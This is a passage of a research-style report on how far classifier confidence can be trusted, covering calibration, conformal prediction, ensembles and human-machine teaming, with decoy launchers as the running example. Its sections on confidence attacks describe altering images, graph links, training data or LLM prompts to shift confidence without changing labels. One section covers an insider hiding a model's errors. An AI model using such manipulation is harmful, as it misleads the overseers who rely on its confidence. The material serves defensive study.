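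Recalibration works well on data similar to the data used to fit it. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied five calibration methods to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them. Across four collections of scientific papers linked by citations, expected calibration error was between 0.010 and 0.055 in 19 of the 20 combinations of method and collection.

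But the correction does little to improve resolution. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) noted in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that recalibration methods usually use only the scores the classifier already reports and keep their ranking. If the classifier gave a dummy launcher a higher confidence than a real one before the correction, it generally still does afterwards.

### Declining to answer

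Ranking images by confidence matters for selective prediction, in which a person or another sensor handles every image that falls below a confidence threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The invented operator from the first section was right on 84 of 100 images. With a perfect ranking, every right answer would have had a higher confidence than every wrong one, so accepting the 80 most confident answers would have let through no mistakes. The operator's actual ranking let through 4, which put accuracy on the accepted images 5 percentage points below the best possible. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) traces this kind of shortfall to five sources of error. One of them is ranking error, which calibration alone can't repair, so he recommends methods that improve the order of the scores.

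### Asking several networks

One such method is an ensemble, in which engineers train several networks on the same images from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training images, because training pushes them toward the same answers there, but they are less likely to agree on other inputs. If three networks give an odd-looking vehicle launcher probabilities of 99%, 55% and 20%, the ensemble outputs 58%.

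The disadvantage is that five networks take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. Rabanser found a version that needs less computing. It saves copies of a single network at intervals during training and checks how much their answers disagree. He reports that it matched or beat the best existing methods for selective prediction.

An ensemble flags an input as doubtful only if its members disagree about it. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcuts, and the images evolved to fool one network sometimes fooled others. If every member relies on the launcher's outline, they will all classify a dummy with the right outline as a launcher.

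### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Some out-of-distribution scores use the overall level of the category scores, which softmax discards. One is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all categories. It is 4.07 for the earlier scores of 4, 1 and 0 and −5.93 for −6, −9 and −10, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. A system can flag inputs for which this value is unusually low. However, Hein and colleagues concluded from their theorem on ReLU networks that methods using only the network's output can't identify inputs very far from the training data.

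Other methods go back to the training images. The trust score of Jiang and colleagues first removes outliers from each category and then compares two distances:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest category other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted category}}$$

Suppose a classifier answers "launcher" for an image at distance 2 from the known launchers and 6 from the known trucks. The trust score is 6/2 = 3, which supports the answer. If the distances were 5 and 4, the score would be 0.8, which casts doubt on the answer because the image is closer to the trucks. An object unlike anything in the training set might be at distances 50 and 54, for a score of 1.08, which is also low.

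In their experiments, this score distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier's own confidence did when inputs had few or a moderate number of features. Inputs with very many features, such as images, were harder, and the result depended on which internal layer supplied the distances. Their theorem shows only that a classifier with a high score probably agrees with the best possible classifier for that kind of data, which can also be wrong. If the network represents an inflatable almost exactly as it represents a launcher, the inflatable would also be at distances 2 and 6 and get the same score of 3.

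### Training for low confidence away from the data

Engineers can also change what the network learns. Hein and colleagues did this by adding images that belong to no category. Half of each training batch consisted of noise, made from random pixels or from training images with their pixels shuffled, and the network lost marks for any confidence above an even split across the categories. In a stricter version, the training program searched around each noise image for the nearby variant with the highest confidence and penalised that instead. These are the average confidences of the network trained on CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten categories:

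| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | With noise images | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ten categories | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a set with other categories | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs altered to cause mistakes | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

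With ten categories, 10% is the lowest confidence possible, so the noise result is the best possible. The network's accuracy held steady, with an error rate between 8.4% and 8.9%. After the strictest training, a threshold that kept 95% of the genuine photographs let through 12% of the house numbers, down from 78%.

The third row matters most for decoys. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but of different things, and neither training method lowered average confidence on them by more than 0.3 points. The network learned to doubt images that look like nothing in particular, but a decoy closely resembles one of its categories. The networks date from 2018, and newer models start out better on ordinary photographs, but nothing about the method suggests that training on noise could make a network doubt a good imitation.

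Even with the strictest version, multiplying a noise image by a large enough number produced 99.9% confidence, although the typical factor needed for the CIFAR-10 network rose from 8 to 45.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is the only one of these methods with a guarantee. It gives a set of answers, rather than one answer with a confidence score, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The common version, split conformal prediction, has three steps.

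Engineers first set aside some labelled images, say 99, which the network hasn't trained on. For each they compute a score, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true category, so a high score means the network did badly. They then sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$ that is the 90th score. Call it $q$. For a new image $x$, the set contains every category whose score would be no worse than that:

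$$C(x) = \{\,k : 1 - p_k(x) \le q\,\}, \qquad P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If $q$ is 0.7, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives an image 95% for launcher, the set is {launcher}. If it gives 55% for launcher and 40% for truck, the set is {launcher, truck}. The method expresses doubt by including more than one category.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. This is true however good the network is, but a poor network produces sets so large that they are of little use.

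The argument holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change their statistics. Qian and Xing (2025) stress in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that the guarantee depends critically on this condition and that changes in the data often violate it.

The promised rate is also an average over all images. Suppose that a classifier has a decoy category and that, of every 100 objects, 80 are launchers and 20 are decoys. Its sets could reach 90% by containing the true answer for all 80 launchers and only 10 of the 20 decoys. If the enemy then made half of the objects decoys, the rate would fall to 75%, even if the launchers and decoys looked the same as before. If the classifier has no decoy category, its set for a decoy can never contain the right answer.

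### What an opponent can want from a confidence score

An opponent can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer, so that a dummy passes the threshold and draws a missile. The opponent can also make it doubt a right answer, so that the system refers a real launcher to a person who may not look at it for ten minutes. Both attacks defeat selective prediction, and the second exploits the referral step that was meant as a safeguard. An opponent can also create this doubt physically, by leaving a real launcher with a sagging cover or a visible seam so that it resembles a balloon.

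Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate both aims with a bank that uses a classifier to predict which customers will default. The bank suffers unexpected defaults if it underestimates its risks, and loses customers by charging too much if it overestimates them. They add that an attacker could also disturb the confidence scores just to get the model taken out of service, since a careful operator monitors calibration and withdraws a model that looks abnormal.

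The attacker may be an insider. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors or to deny people a service while its accuracy stays high. An institution could make its model report low confidence on applicants it would rather not serve. He proposes an audit that looks for groups of cases where the model is usually right but reports low confidence, with cryptographic proof that the institution ran the model it claims to run. The audit needs test cases of the affected kind, which a military buyer might not have.

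Attacks of this kind can leave every label unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test misses them. For example, a classifier might be right on 80 of 100 images, with 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A system that acts on any answer with more than 90% confidence would act on 80 images and make no mistakes. An attack could then lower confidence in the right answers to 60% and raise confidence in the wrong answers to 95%. The classifier would still be 80% accurate, but the system would act on 20 images and be wrong about all of them.

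Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) show in *Calibration Attacks* that, for a classifier with $K$ categories and accuracy $q$, the worst possible calibration error without changing any label is $1 - q/K$. It occurs when every wrong answer has 100% confidence and every right answer has the lowest confidence at which its category still ranks first. The worst error is 0.60 for the two-category classifier above, and would be 0.98 with 40 types of vehicle at the same accuracy.

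Calibration tests would detect such an attack, but they need the true category of each image. Engineers have it in a laboratory, but in the field they may get it weeks later or never.

### How attacks have changed reported confidence

Image classifiers did worst. Emde and colleagues allowed changes of at most 2/255 to a photograph, about two steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels, and required the label to stay the same. The calibration error of ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet, rose from 0.037 to 0.472. This attack lowered the probability of the true category, so the attacker must know that category, as someone who has built a dummy would. Attacks that only raised confidence in the network's chosen answer produced an error of 0.237, and attacks that only lowered it produced an error of 0.252.

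Obadinma and colleagues found similar weaknesses in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, using test images that included German road signs. Their attacks needed few queries, and some required no knowledge of the model's internals. One variant made the confidence scores random. It did less damage than the worst case, but the scores looked reasonable, so a person watching would have had little reason to question them.

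Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a different failure in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to written descriptions. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, they report that its uncertainty often decreased when someone had altered the images to cause mistakes, although people usually expect uncertainty to increase as images become harder. On several sets of images, CLIP was both less accurate and less uncertain on the altered versions, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would have sent fewer of the attacked images than of the clean ones.

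Graph models were affected less evenly. Dang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model but can change only the links attached to one item, much as a fraudster can change only their own transactions. Across 100 attempts, their strongest attack lowered confidence by an average of 36 points without changing any label. They point out that a fraud score lowered from 99% to 60% might no longer trigger an automatic block.

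Their attack to raise confidence was much weaker, although they describe it as consistently effective. Calibration error rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, by 0.034 at most, and fell in six. One method, which adjusts the weights of the links, showed no rise on any of the four datasets.

Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. That makes sense for attacks that lower confidence, because an accurate model's confidence can fall further below its accuracy. But under the usual definition of calibration error, it doesn't hold for attacks that raise confidence. A model with 100% confidence in every answer has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is smaller for a more accurate model.

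Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied the confidence that language models state in words, such as "B, 80%". They altered questions in ways meant to keep their meaning and recorded how the stated confidence changed. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, but typical effects were smaller. For two of the methods, confidence fell by 6 and 8 points, averaged over the main models and types of question. Between 29% and 43% of the questions were affected, and confidence in those fell by about 18 points.

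The same two methods also changed 22% and 42% of the answers that had been right, so an accuracy test would have revealed these attacks, unlike the ones on images. The experiments used older models, mainly Llama-3 and GPT-3.5, and tested only attacks meant to lower confidence. They show that stated confidence is fragile, but not whether an attacker could make a language model more confident that a dummy is real.

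An opponent can also tamper with the training data. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which this made a network highly confident about chosen unfamiliar inputs without changing its labels.

### Training against the attack

The obvious defense is adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. Emde and colleagues found that it helped. At the same limit, the worst calibration error on ImageNet was 0.135 for an adversarially trained ResNet50, compared with 0.472 for the ordinary one.

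The protection raised the calibration error without any attack from 0.037 to 0.090. On CIFAR-10 it did more harm than good. The adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 0.207 on clean images, higher than the ordinary network's 0.188 under its worst attack. The errors seem to be mostly underconfidence, since an attack that raised the confidence of the adversarially trained ImageNet network reduced its calibration error to 0.009. A commander might prefer underconfidence to overconfidence, but a classifier that is slightly underconfident about every image is of little help in choosing which ones to check.

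This kind of training usually protects the labels, and Emde and colleagues propose training against attacks on calibration as well. Obadinma and colleagues tried this and a range of other defences, and found that all had significant limitations. The value of one of their own proposals depends on what the attacker wants. They reasoned that a good classifier is normally confident, so low confidence scores are often a sign of attack, and they raised those scores. That would help against an attacker who tries to create false doubt, but it would also remove genuine doubt about a clumsy dummy.

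A more promising approach, from work by Stutz and colleagues that they cite, trains the network to report low confidence on attacked images, so that a confidence threshold can filter them out. This connects the defence to selective prediction.

Lu and colleagues changed what CLIP's uncertainty measures. They treated the model's output for each category as an amount of evidence $\alpha_k$, and defined the uncertainty that comes from too little evidence as

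$$\frac{C}{\sum_k \alpha_k + C}$$

where $C$ is the number of categories. With three categories, evidence of 8, 1 and 1 gives the first category an 80% share, and so does evidence of 80, 10 and 10. The uncertainty is 0.23 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The formula therefore keeps the information about overall level that softmax discards. They then trained the model so that an attacked image would produce a similar pattern and amount of evidence to the clean one, and report better calibrated uncertainty under attack across 16 benchmarks, with accuracy on clean images still strong.

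Training does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand an attack nobody has tried. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) note in *CalCErt* that stronger attacks frequently defeat training-based defences, which is why researchers seek mathematical guarantees.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can alter the output by more than a stated amount. The usual technique is smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and combines the results. A small change to the image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so engineers can calculate a radius within which the label can't change and the confidence must stay between two limits.

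Emde and colleagues use those limits to calculate the worst possible Brier score, which occurs when every right answer has its lowest permitted confidence and every wrong answer its highest. The invented classifier that gave every image 95% had a Brier score of 0.1825. If a certificate limited its confidence to between 85% and 99%, no attack within the radius could raise the score above about 0.214. The worst-case expected calibration error is harder to find, because a tiny change in confidence can move an answer into another bin. Emde and colleagues could only approximate it, so the certificate isn't a strict proof for that measure.

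Fillioux and colleagues certify models that are already trained, using medical images. Their upper limit on the calibration error in each confidence bin is the sum of the error measured on clean images, an allowance for having few images, and an allowance for how far the confidence could move. The allowance for having few images is alone about 0.14 for a bin with 100 images and 0.30 for one with 20. The allowance for movement uses the slope of the confidence at each image in place of the steepest slope nearby, so this certificate is also approximate.

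In tests with two smaller vision transformers, the true error stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of bins under five kinds of disturbance, compared with less than half for the alternatives. But the limits were loose, differing from the true error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. A bin with a true error of 0.1 could easily have a certified limit of 0.5, which is of little use. When the test images differed somewhat from the calibration images, the limit for another network, ResNet18, held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

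Researchers have extended conformal prediction in a similar way. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews evidence that standard attacks undermine the ordinary version, and describes several repairs. Most repairs add a step to the argument about ranks. They enlarge the sets so that if the set for a clean image contains the true category, the set for any altered version within the radius does too. This also enlarges the sets for honest images, so the classifier appears less certain about them.

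*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computing needed for smoothing, but its guarantee holds only on average over images, not for each image. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also lets users keep the ordinary small sets and calculate how far the 90% coverage could fall for each size of change to the image.

Qian and Xing applied an attack to the calibration images. As this attack grew stronger, the share of prediction sets containing the true answer moved steadily in one direction, so engineers can choose the strength of the calibration attack to suit the attacks they expect. One setting kept the share close to its target over a range of attack strengths. Adversarial training of the network also made the sets smaller. Engineers still have to guess how strong the opponent's attack will be.

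### Whether a decoy falls inside any of these guarantees

The certificates cover only tiny changes to an image. Fillioux and colleagues used a radius of 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by less than a tenth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. If a dummy occupies 40 by 40 pixels and differs from the real launcher by a tenth of the brightness range in each of its 4800 pixel values, the difference is 0.1 × √4800, or about 6.9, which is nearly 70 times the radius. A camouflage net over a real launcher would probably change the image more than that.

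A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because the certificates assume that the true category stays the same while the image changes. This is reasonable for a real launcher with a pattern painted on it, but a dummy has a different true category and almost the same image. If a dummy's image lay within the radius of a real launcher's image, the certificate would guarantee that the classifier calls the dummy a launcher, as the deceiver intended.

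Robust conformal prediction has the same limitation. It assumes that an opponent starts with a clean image from the same source as the calibration images and then alters it. An image of an inflatable launcher has no clean version, because the object was never a real launcher.

An army can still get a guarantee that covers decoys if it has examples of them. It would add a decoy category to the classifier and calculate a separate value of $q$ from decoys alone, so that the 90% guarantee applied to decoys whatever their share of the objects on the battlefield. This requires at least nine decoys that the classifier hasn't trained on. With only nine, $q$ is the worst of their scores, so "decoy" would probably appear in many sets for real launchers too. With more decoys, $q$ depends less on any one unusual example.

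That guarantee holds only while the enemy's decoys resemble the ones in the sample, so an enemy can break it by changing the design or supplier, without attacking the software. The army can check the guarantee, however, which it can't do with an operator's unease. If troops later inspect 30 objects that turn out to be decoys, the sets for about 27 of them should have included "decoy". If only 15 did, the design has probably changed and the calibration needs new examples. Until someone reaches the objects and identifies them, the classifier's reported confidence gives no sign of the problem.

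## People and classifiers tested on the same inputs

An operator looking at the same image as a classifier might notice what the classifier missed. This helps only if the two misread different images and at least one shows some doubt when wrong. Most of the experiments on lies, emails and faces tested only people, and the tests of calibration under attack tested only machines, so neither can show whether people and classifiers meet these conditions.

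Several studies have shown people and classifiers the same images, but none used military decoys. Most recorded which label each chose or how often each was right, and only a few asked people how sure they were.

### Guessing a machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether images that fool classifiers are meaningless to people, as researchers often describe them. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 participants. In most of the experiments, participants learned that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, then tried to guess those answers.

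The first experiment used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each participant saw a pattern with two labels, the one AlexNet had given it and one taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The other experiments varied the images and the choices:

| Images | Choice | People who matched the machine more often than chance | Images matched more often than chance |
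|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels, asked simply "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images like television static | Which image fits a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | Any digit except the original | 89% | 73% |
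| 22 photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 computer-modelled objects with a misleading texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

With 48 labels, a guesser is right only about 2% of the time, so beating chance is a low bar. In the 48-label version, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for only 63% of the patterns. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could decipher attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount.

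All eight experiments measured which label people chose, and none measured their confidence. Even the participants who simply named what they saw had to answer the question "If you had to pick a label for it, what would you pick?" Suppose 100 people each think an orange blob is 40% likely to be a bagel, 30% likely to be a pretzel and 30% likely to be a pinwheel. All 100 would choose "bagel", even though each of them thinks that answer is probably wrong. Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying softmax to a whole group's votes could produce high confidence for such images, as it does for a network. But that number would measure how much people agreed on the best available label, not how confident each person was.

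They also point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking as if it really is that thing. A rubber duck resembles a duck, but nobody mistakes it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't make this distinction, and neither could the participants, who also had to choose from a list. People would surely agree that an inflatable launcher looks like a launcher, but the experiments can't show whether they would have believed that it was one.

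The results also give some reason to doubt people as a safeguard. The textured objects had fooled a network into more than 95% confidence in a wrong label from at least three viewpoints, and most people could guess that label. So some of the features that mislead classifiers are visible to people and suggest the same wrong answer to them, though more weakly. In earlier work that Zhou and Firestone cite, some people who saw an altered picture of a dog for only 63 milliseconds classified it as a cat. The picture's designers had taken human vision into account when altering it.

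### Letting people say that they are unsure

Studies that compare people with classifiers usually make people choose a category, because the classifier has to choose one too. For *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images meant to test modern vision models, 19 students saw each image for two and a half seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 categories. This measures accuracy under time pressure, which missile crews also face, but a crew can also decide to wait.

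Participants who must choose a label have to guess when they see only static, and with ten labels about one guess in ten is right by chance. A "cannot tell" button would let them decline to answer, and researchers could then test whether they decline on the same images as a classifier that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold.

Some experiments instead ask people to rate their confidence in each label. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022), 32 people sorted 102 transformed images into ten categories and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group labelled 2,629 images that had fooled a leading classifier, along with the unaltered versions. They marked their confidence as "Low" when an image was very hard to label and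 "Higher" otherwise. Three colleagues who know the dataset do not represent operators well, but the study does record their doubt about each image.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 60 participants each judged 168 images. They chose between two labels for each image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The participants did not know that the labels were the conflicting answers of two models. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 images, and two people judging the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average. Seventeen other models, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, where chance is 50%.

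Those two figures measure only which label was chosen, so a guess counts as much as a certain answer. They still show that people mostly interpreted these images the same way, since 81.3% agreement would result if about nine in ten people chose the same label for every image. The models agreed with people much less.

None of these ratings separates doubt about what an image shows from doubt about whether someone has tampered with it. *SCOOTER* (2025) comes closer to measuring suspicion, because its participants rate how likely an image is to have been modified. Each person judges 106 images, including real ones, altered ones and six attention checks. But as in the phishing experiments, the task prompts people to look for tampering.

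### Which images each finds hard

A second observer is most useful when the cases that are hard for the first are easy for the second. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*. They compared three sets of labels from ordinary people with the answers of 13 classifiers trained on such labels. The people were right about 82% of the time, and the classifiers 84.5% to 90%.

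Liu and colleagues then sorted the images by how hard they were for the machines, in two ways. One was the classifier's own confidence, and the other was how many of the other classifiers got the image right. Human accuracy hardly followed either. Against machine confidence, it rose along a line with a slope of 0.11:

$$\text{human accuracy} = 0.70 + 0.11 \times \text{machine confidence}$$

On this line, people are right about 76% of the time when the classifier is 50% confident and 81% when it is fully confident. The slope of human accuracy against the number of classifiers that were right was 0.08. People were more accurate than the classifiers where the classifiers had low confidence.

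For the classifiers, the slope was 1.0000 in both cases and the line passed almost exactly through zero. Real confidence scores never fit a line that closely, so the scale probably comes from the classifiers' accuracy, and the fit doesn't show that they were perfectly calibrated. The shallow human slope still means that images classifiers get wrong are not especially hard for people.

The reverse doesn't hold. Liu and colleagues also sorted images by how long people took to label them and by how much people disagreed, using another collection with at least 47 human labels for each image. They measured disagreement as entropy:

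$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose category $i$. If 50 people all say "truck", the entropy is 0. If 45 say "truck" and 5 say "car", it is 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Both people and classifiers did worse on images that people labelled slowly or disagreed about. One explanation is that such images are blurred or ambiguous and lack the information anyone would need, while some images that only machines find hard lack just the features that training taught them to use.

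Human disagreement can therefore measure uncertainty for machines as well as people. The method worked on ordinary photographs, which nobody had arranged to mislead viewers. But if 50 analysts all see a launcher in a picture of a good dummy, the entropy of their labels is zero even though they are all wrong.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, give a reason to expect this problem. They wanted a scale of how unfamiliar an image is to people, who have no training set to compare it with. So they took existing results from people and models who had classified photographs distorted in various ways, such as blurring or loss of contrast, and scored each level of distortion by how much it harmed human performance:

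$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ is people's average accuracy on the distorted images, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ is their average accuracy on undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ is the spread between people on undistorted ones. All three are in log-odds, $\ln(a/(1-a))$ for an accuracy $a$. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the spread is 0.5, the score is (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −3.1. Distortions with the same score are equally hard for people, even if the distortions are very different.

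The scores fell into four groups, from nearly undistorted images to ones where people were only guessing. With mild distortion, people tended to get the same images wrong, and often chose the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues call a distortion a false lead when it hides the right category and suggests a particular wrong one. With severe distortion, people's mistakes were scattered. If this carries over to deception, disagreement among analysts would be a better sign of a very poor image than of a good dummy, which is a false lead built on purpose.

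The study measured accuracy and overlap of errors, not confidence, and only four people judged each level of distortion. Vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks, an older design, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion, but the order reversed under severe distortion. No model's errors resembled people's as much as people's errors resembled each other's. Human-like errors are a drawback for an army that wants a second opinion, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the operator can't catch them, though researchers usually treat such errors as a virtue.

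### Artists and AI-image detectors

The most thorough comparison of confidence on the same inputs concerns commercial deception. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) asked people and automatic detectors to distinguish 280 human artworks from 350 AI-generated images. People answered on a five-step scale from "human art (very confident)" to "AI-generated (very confident)", with "not sure" in the middle. The researchers converted each detector's score, from 0% to 100%, to the same scale.

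The 177 online workers were right 59% of the time, the 3,803 professional artists 75%, and the 13 artists with experience of spotting AI images 83%. The more accurate groups were also more confident. Hive, the best of the commercial detectors, was right 98% of the time and was more confident than the experts. Ha and colleagues left "not sure" answers out of the accuracy figures because they saw no fair way to score them, so the figures don't show how many mistakes people avoided by answering "not sure". Only 0.54% of Hive's scores fell in the uncertain middle band.

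Experts made more false alarms than misses. They called 21% of human artworks AI-generated, mostly because they mistook human artists' errors for signs of AI. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for instance, they noticed that the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, but this was the error of an inexperienced or careless artist.

The researchers then altered both kinds of image with Glaze, a tool artists use to stop AI models from imitating them. Glaze makes barely visible changes meant to make the models misread an artwork's style. The researchers also tested combining Hive with one expert, using the more confident answer when the two disagreed.

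| Judge | Unaltered images: accuracy | Human art called AI | AI images called human | Altered images: accuracy | Human art called AI | AI images called human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 98.0% | 0% | 3.2% | 87.1% | 6.1% | 19.7% |
| One expert | 83.0% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 84.8% | 23.1% | 7.5% |
| Both, more confident answer wins | 92.2% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 6.1% | 8.8% |

On altered images, the team did better than either Hive or the experts alone, but on unaltered images it did worse than Hive alone. Hive made no false alarms on unaltered human art, so all of the team's false alarms came from experts who were confidently wrong. A team like this is more accurate than the classifier alone when someone is deceiving the classifier but less accurate otherwise, and an operator doesn't know in advance which situation applies.

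The gain is also small in absolute terms. The percentages for altered images are consistent with about 130 judgments, with 17 mistakes by Hive and 10 by the team. All the experts used Glaze on their own work, so they probably knew what traces it leaves. An analyst who had never seen the enemy's camouflage would not have that advantage.

### Weighting each answer by its confidence

Choosing the more confident answer is a crude rule, because one judge's 90% may be more reliable than another's. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses past results to set how much each judge's confidence counts. For a choice between two options, the method has three steps.

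First, each judge's answer becomes a signed number. The size is the judge's confidence, and the sign is positive for the first option and negative for the second. Next, each number is multiplied by that judge's weight, and the products are added together with a constant:

$$E = \beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M$$

where $x_H$ is the person's signed confidence, $x_M$ is the machine's, and the $\beta$s are the constant and the weights. Finally, a logistic function turns the total into a probability for the first option:

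$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E}}$$

The weights come from logistic regression on earlier cases with known answers. A judge whose answers and confidence predicted the truth well gets a large weight. Adding judges only requires adding terms, and a version of the regression handles more than two options.

Yáñez and colleagues tried the method on data from two earlier experiments. In one, 145 people classified photographs with added noise into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The machines were five classifiers, each given one round of training on noisy images. When the noise was heavy, most of the classifiers were more accurate than people, but adding a person to any team of one or two classifiers still made the team more accurate.

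The benefit came from having judges who made different mistakes, not from their confidence. When the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, so that only the choice and the weight counted, teams with a person did just as well. Teams of classifiers alone did better, perhaps because the classifiers' confidence carried little useful information on these images.

In the other experiment, 171 neuroscience experts tried to tell the real abstract of a published study from a version with altered findings, and rated their confidence on a slider. Three Llama 2 language models did the same task. Each model picked the version whose wording was more predictable to it, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert again improved every team of models. This time the benefit depended on confidence.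 When every answer counted as equally confident, adding an expert no longer helped reliably.

The experts were right more often when they were more confident, with accuracy of 63% at low confidence, 67% at moderate and 82% at high. Yáñez and colleagues call this good calibration, but this report calls it resolution. The method needs resolution but can tolerate experts who are consistently overconfident, because the weights can correct for that.

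The method therefore needs judges who make mistakes on different inputs, and their confidence helps only if each judge is less sure when wrong. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people and image classifiers meet the first condition on ordinary photographs. They measured how often two judges were both right or both wrong on a balanced set of right and wrong answers, where unrelated mistakes would give 0.5. Pairs of a person and a classifier scored 0.46 to 0.50, while pairs of classifiers scored about 0.6 or more, even when trained on different people's labels.

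A deceiver can undermine both conditions. A decoy that copies the features people and classifiers both look for can fool them at the same time, and the classifier can be as confident about the decoy as it is about a real target. The weights are also vulnerable because they reflect how reliable each judge was on past images. If few of those images showed decoys, the weights will overstate the classifier's accuracy once the enemy starts using them.

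### When the confident classifier is wrong

Suppose, as an invented case, that an army has fitted the weights to ordinary images, on which the classifier did better than its operators. The classifier's weight is 3, the operator's is 2 and the constant is zero. The classifier reports "launcher" at 95% for an inflatable, while the operator thinks that the object is probably a decoy but is only 60% sure. Counting "launcher" as positive,

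$$E = 3 \times 0.95 - 2 \times 0.60 = 1.65, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.65}} \approx 0.84$$

The team reports an 84% chance that the object is a launcher, although the operator correctly judged it to be a decoy. Even if the operator had been 100% confident in "decoy", the total would still be 0.85 and the team would report a 70% chance of a launcher. With these weights, the operator can overrule the classifier only if the classifier's confidence is below 67%, so the operator can't correct a classifier that confidently mistakes a good decoy for a launcher.

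Ignoring confidence doesn't help either, since the weights alone give 3 − 2 = 1 and a probability of 73%. This result is reasonable given the past images, because the classifier's answer should usually be favored over that of an operator who was usually less reliable. But the formula has no input that shows this image is different.

Alternatively, if the operator and the classifier give different labels, nobody acts until the site has been checked again, such as by another pass, another sensor or another analyst. The operator's 60% confidence is then enough to stop the attack, because the rule ignores both confidence levels.

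The invented set of 100 images from the first section shows what this rule gains and misses. The classifier labeled every image a launcher with 95% confidence. The operator labeled 8 of the 20 decoys and 4 of the 80 real launchers as decoys, with 60% confidence on every decoy and 90% on every launcher.

| Rule | Accepted as launchers | Decoys among them | Sent for a second look | Real launchers held up |
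|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident answer wins | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second look if the two disagree | 88 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Second look if they disagree or the operator is below 80% | 76 | 0 | 24 | 4 |

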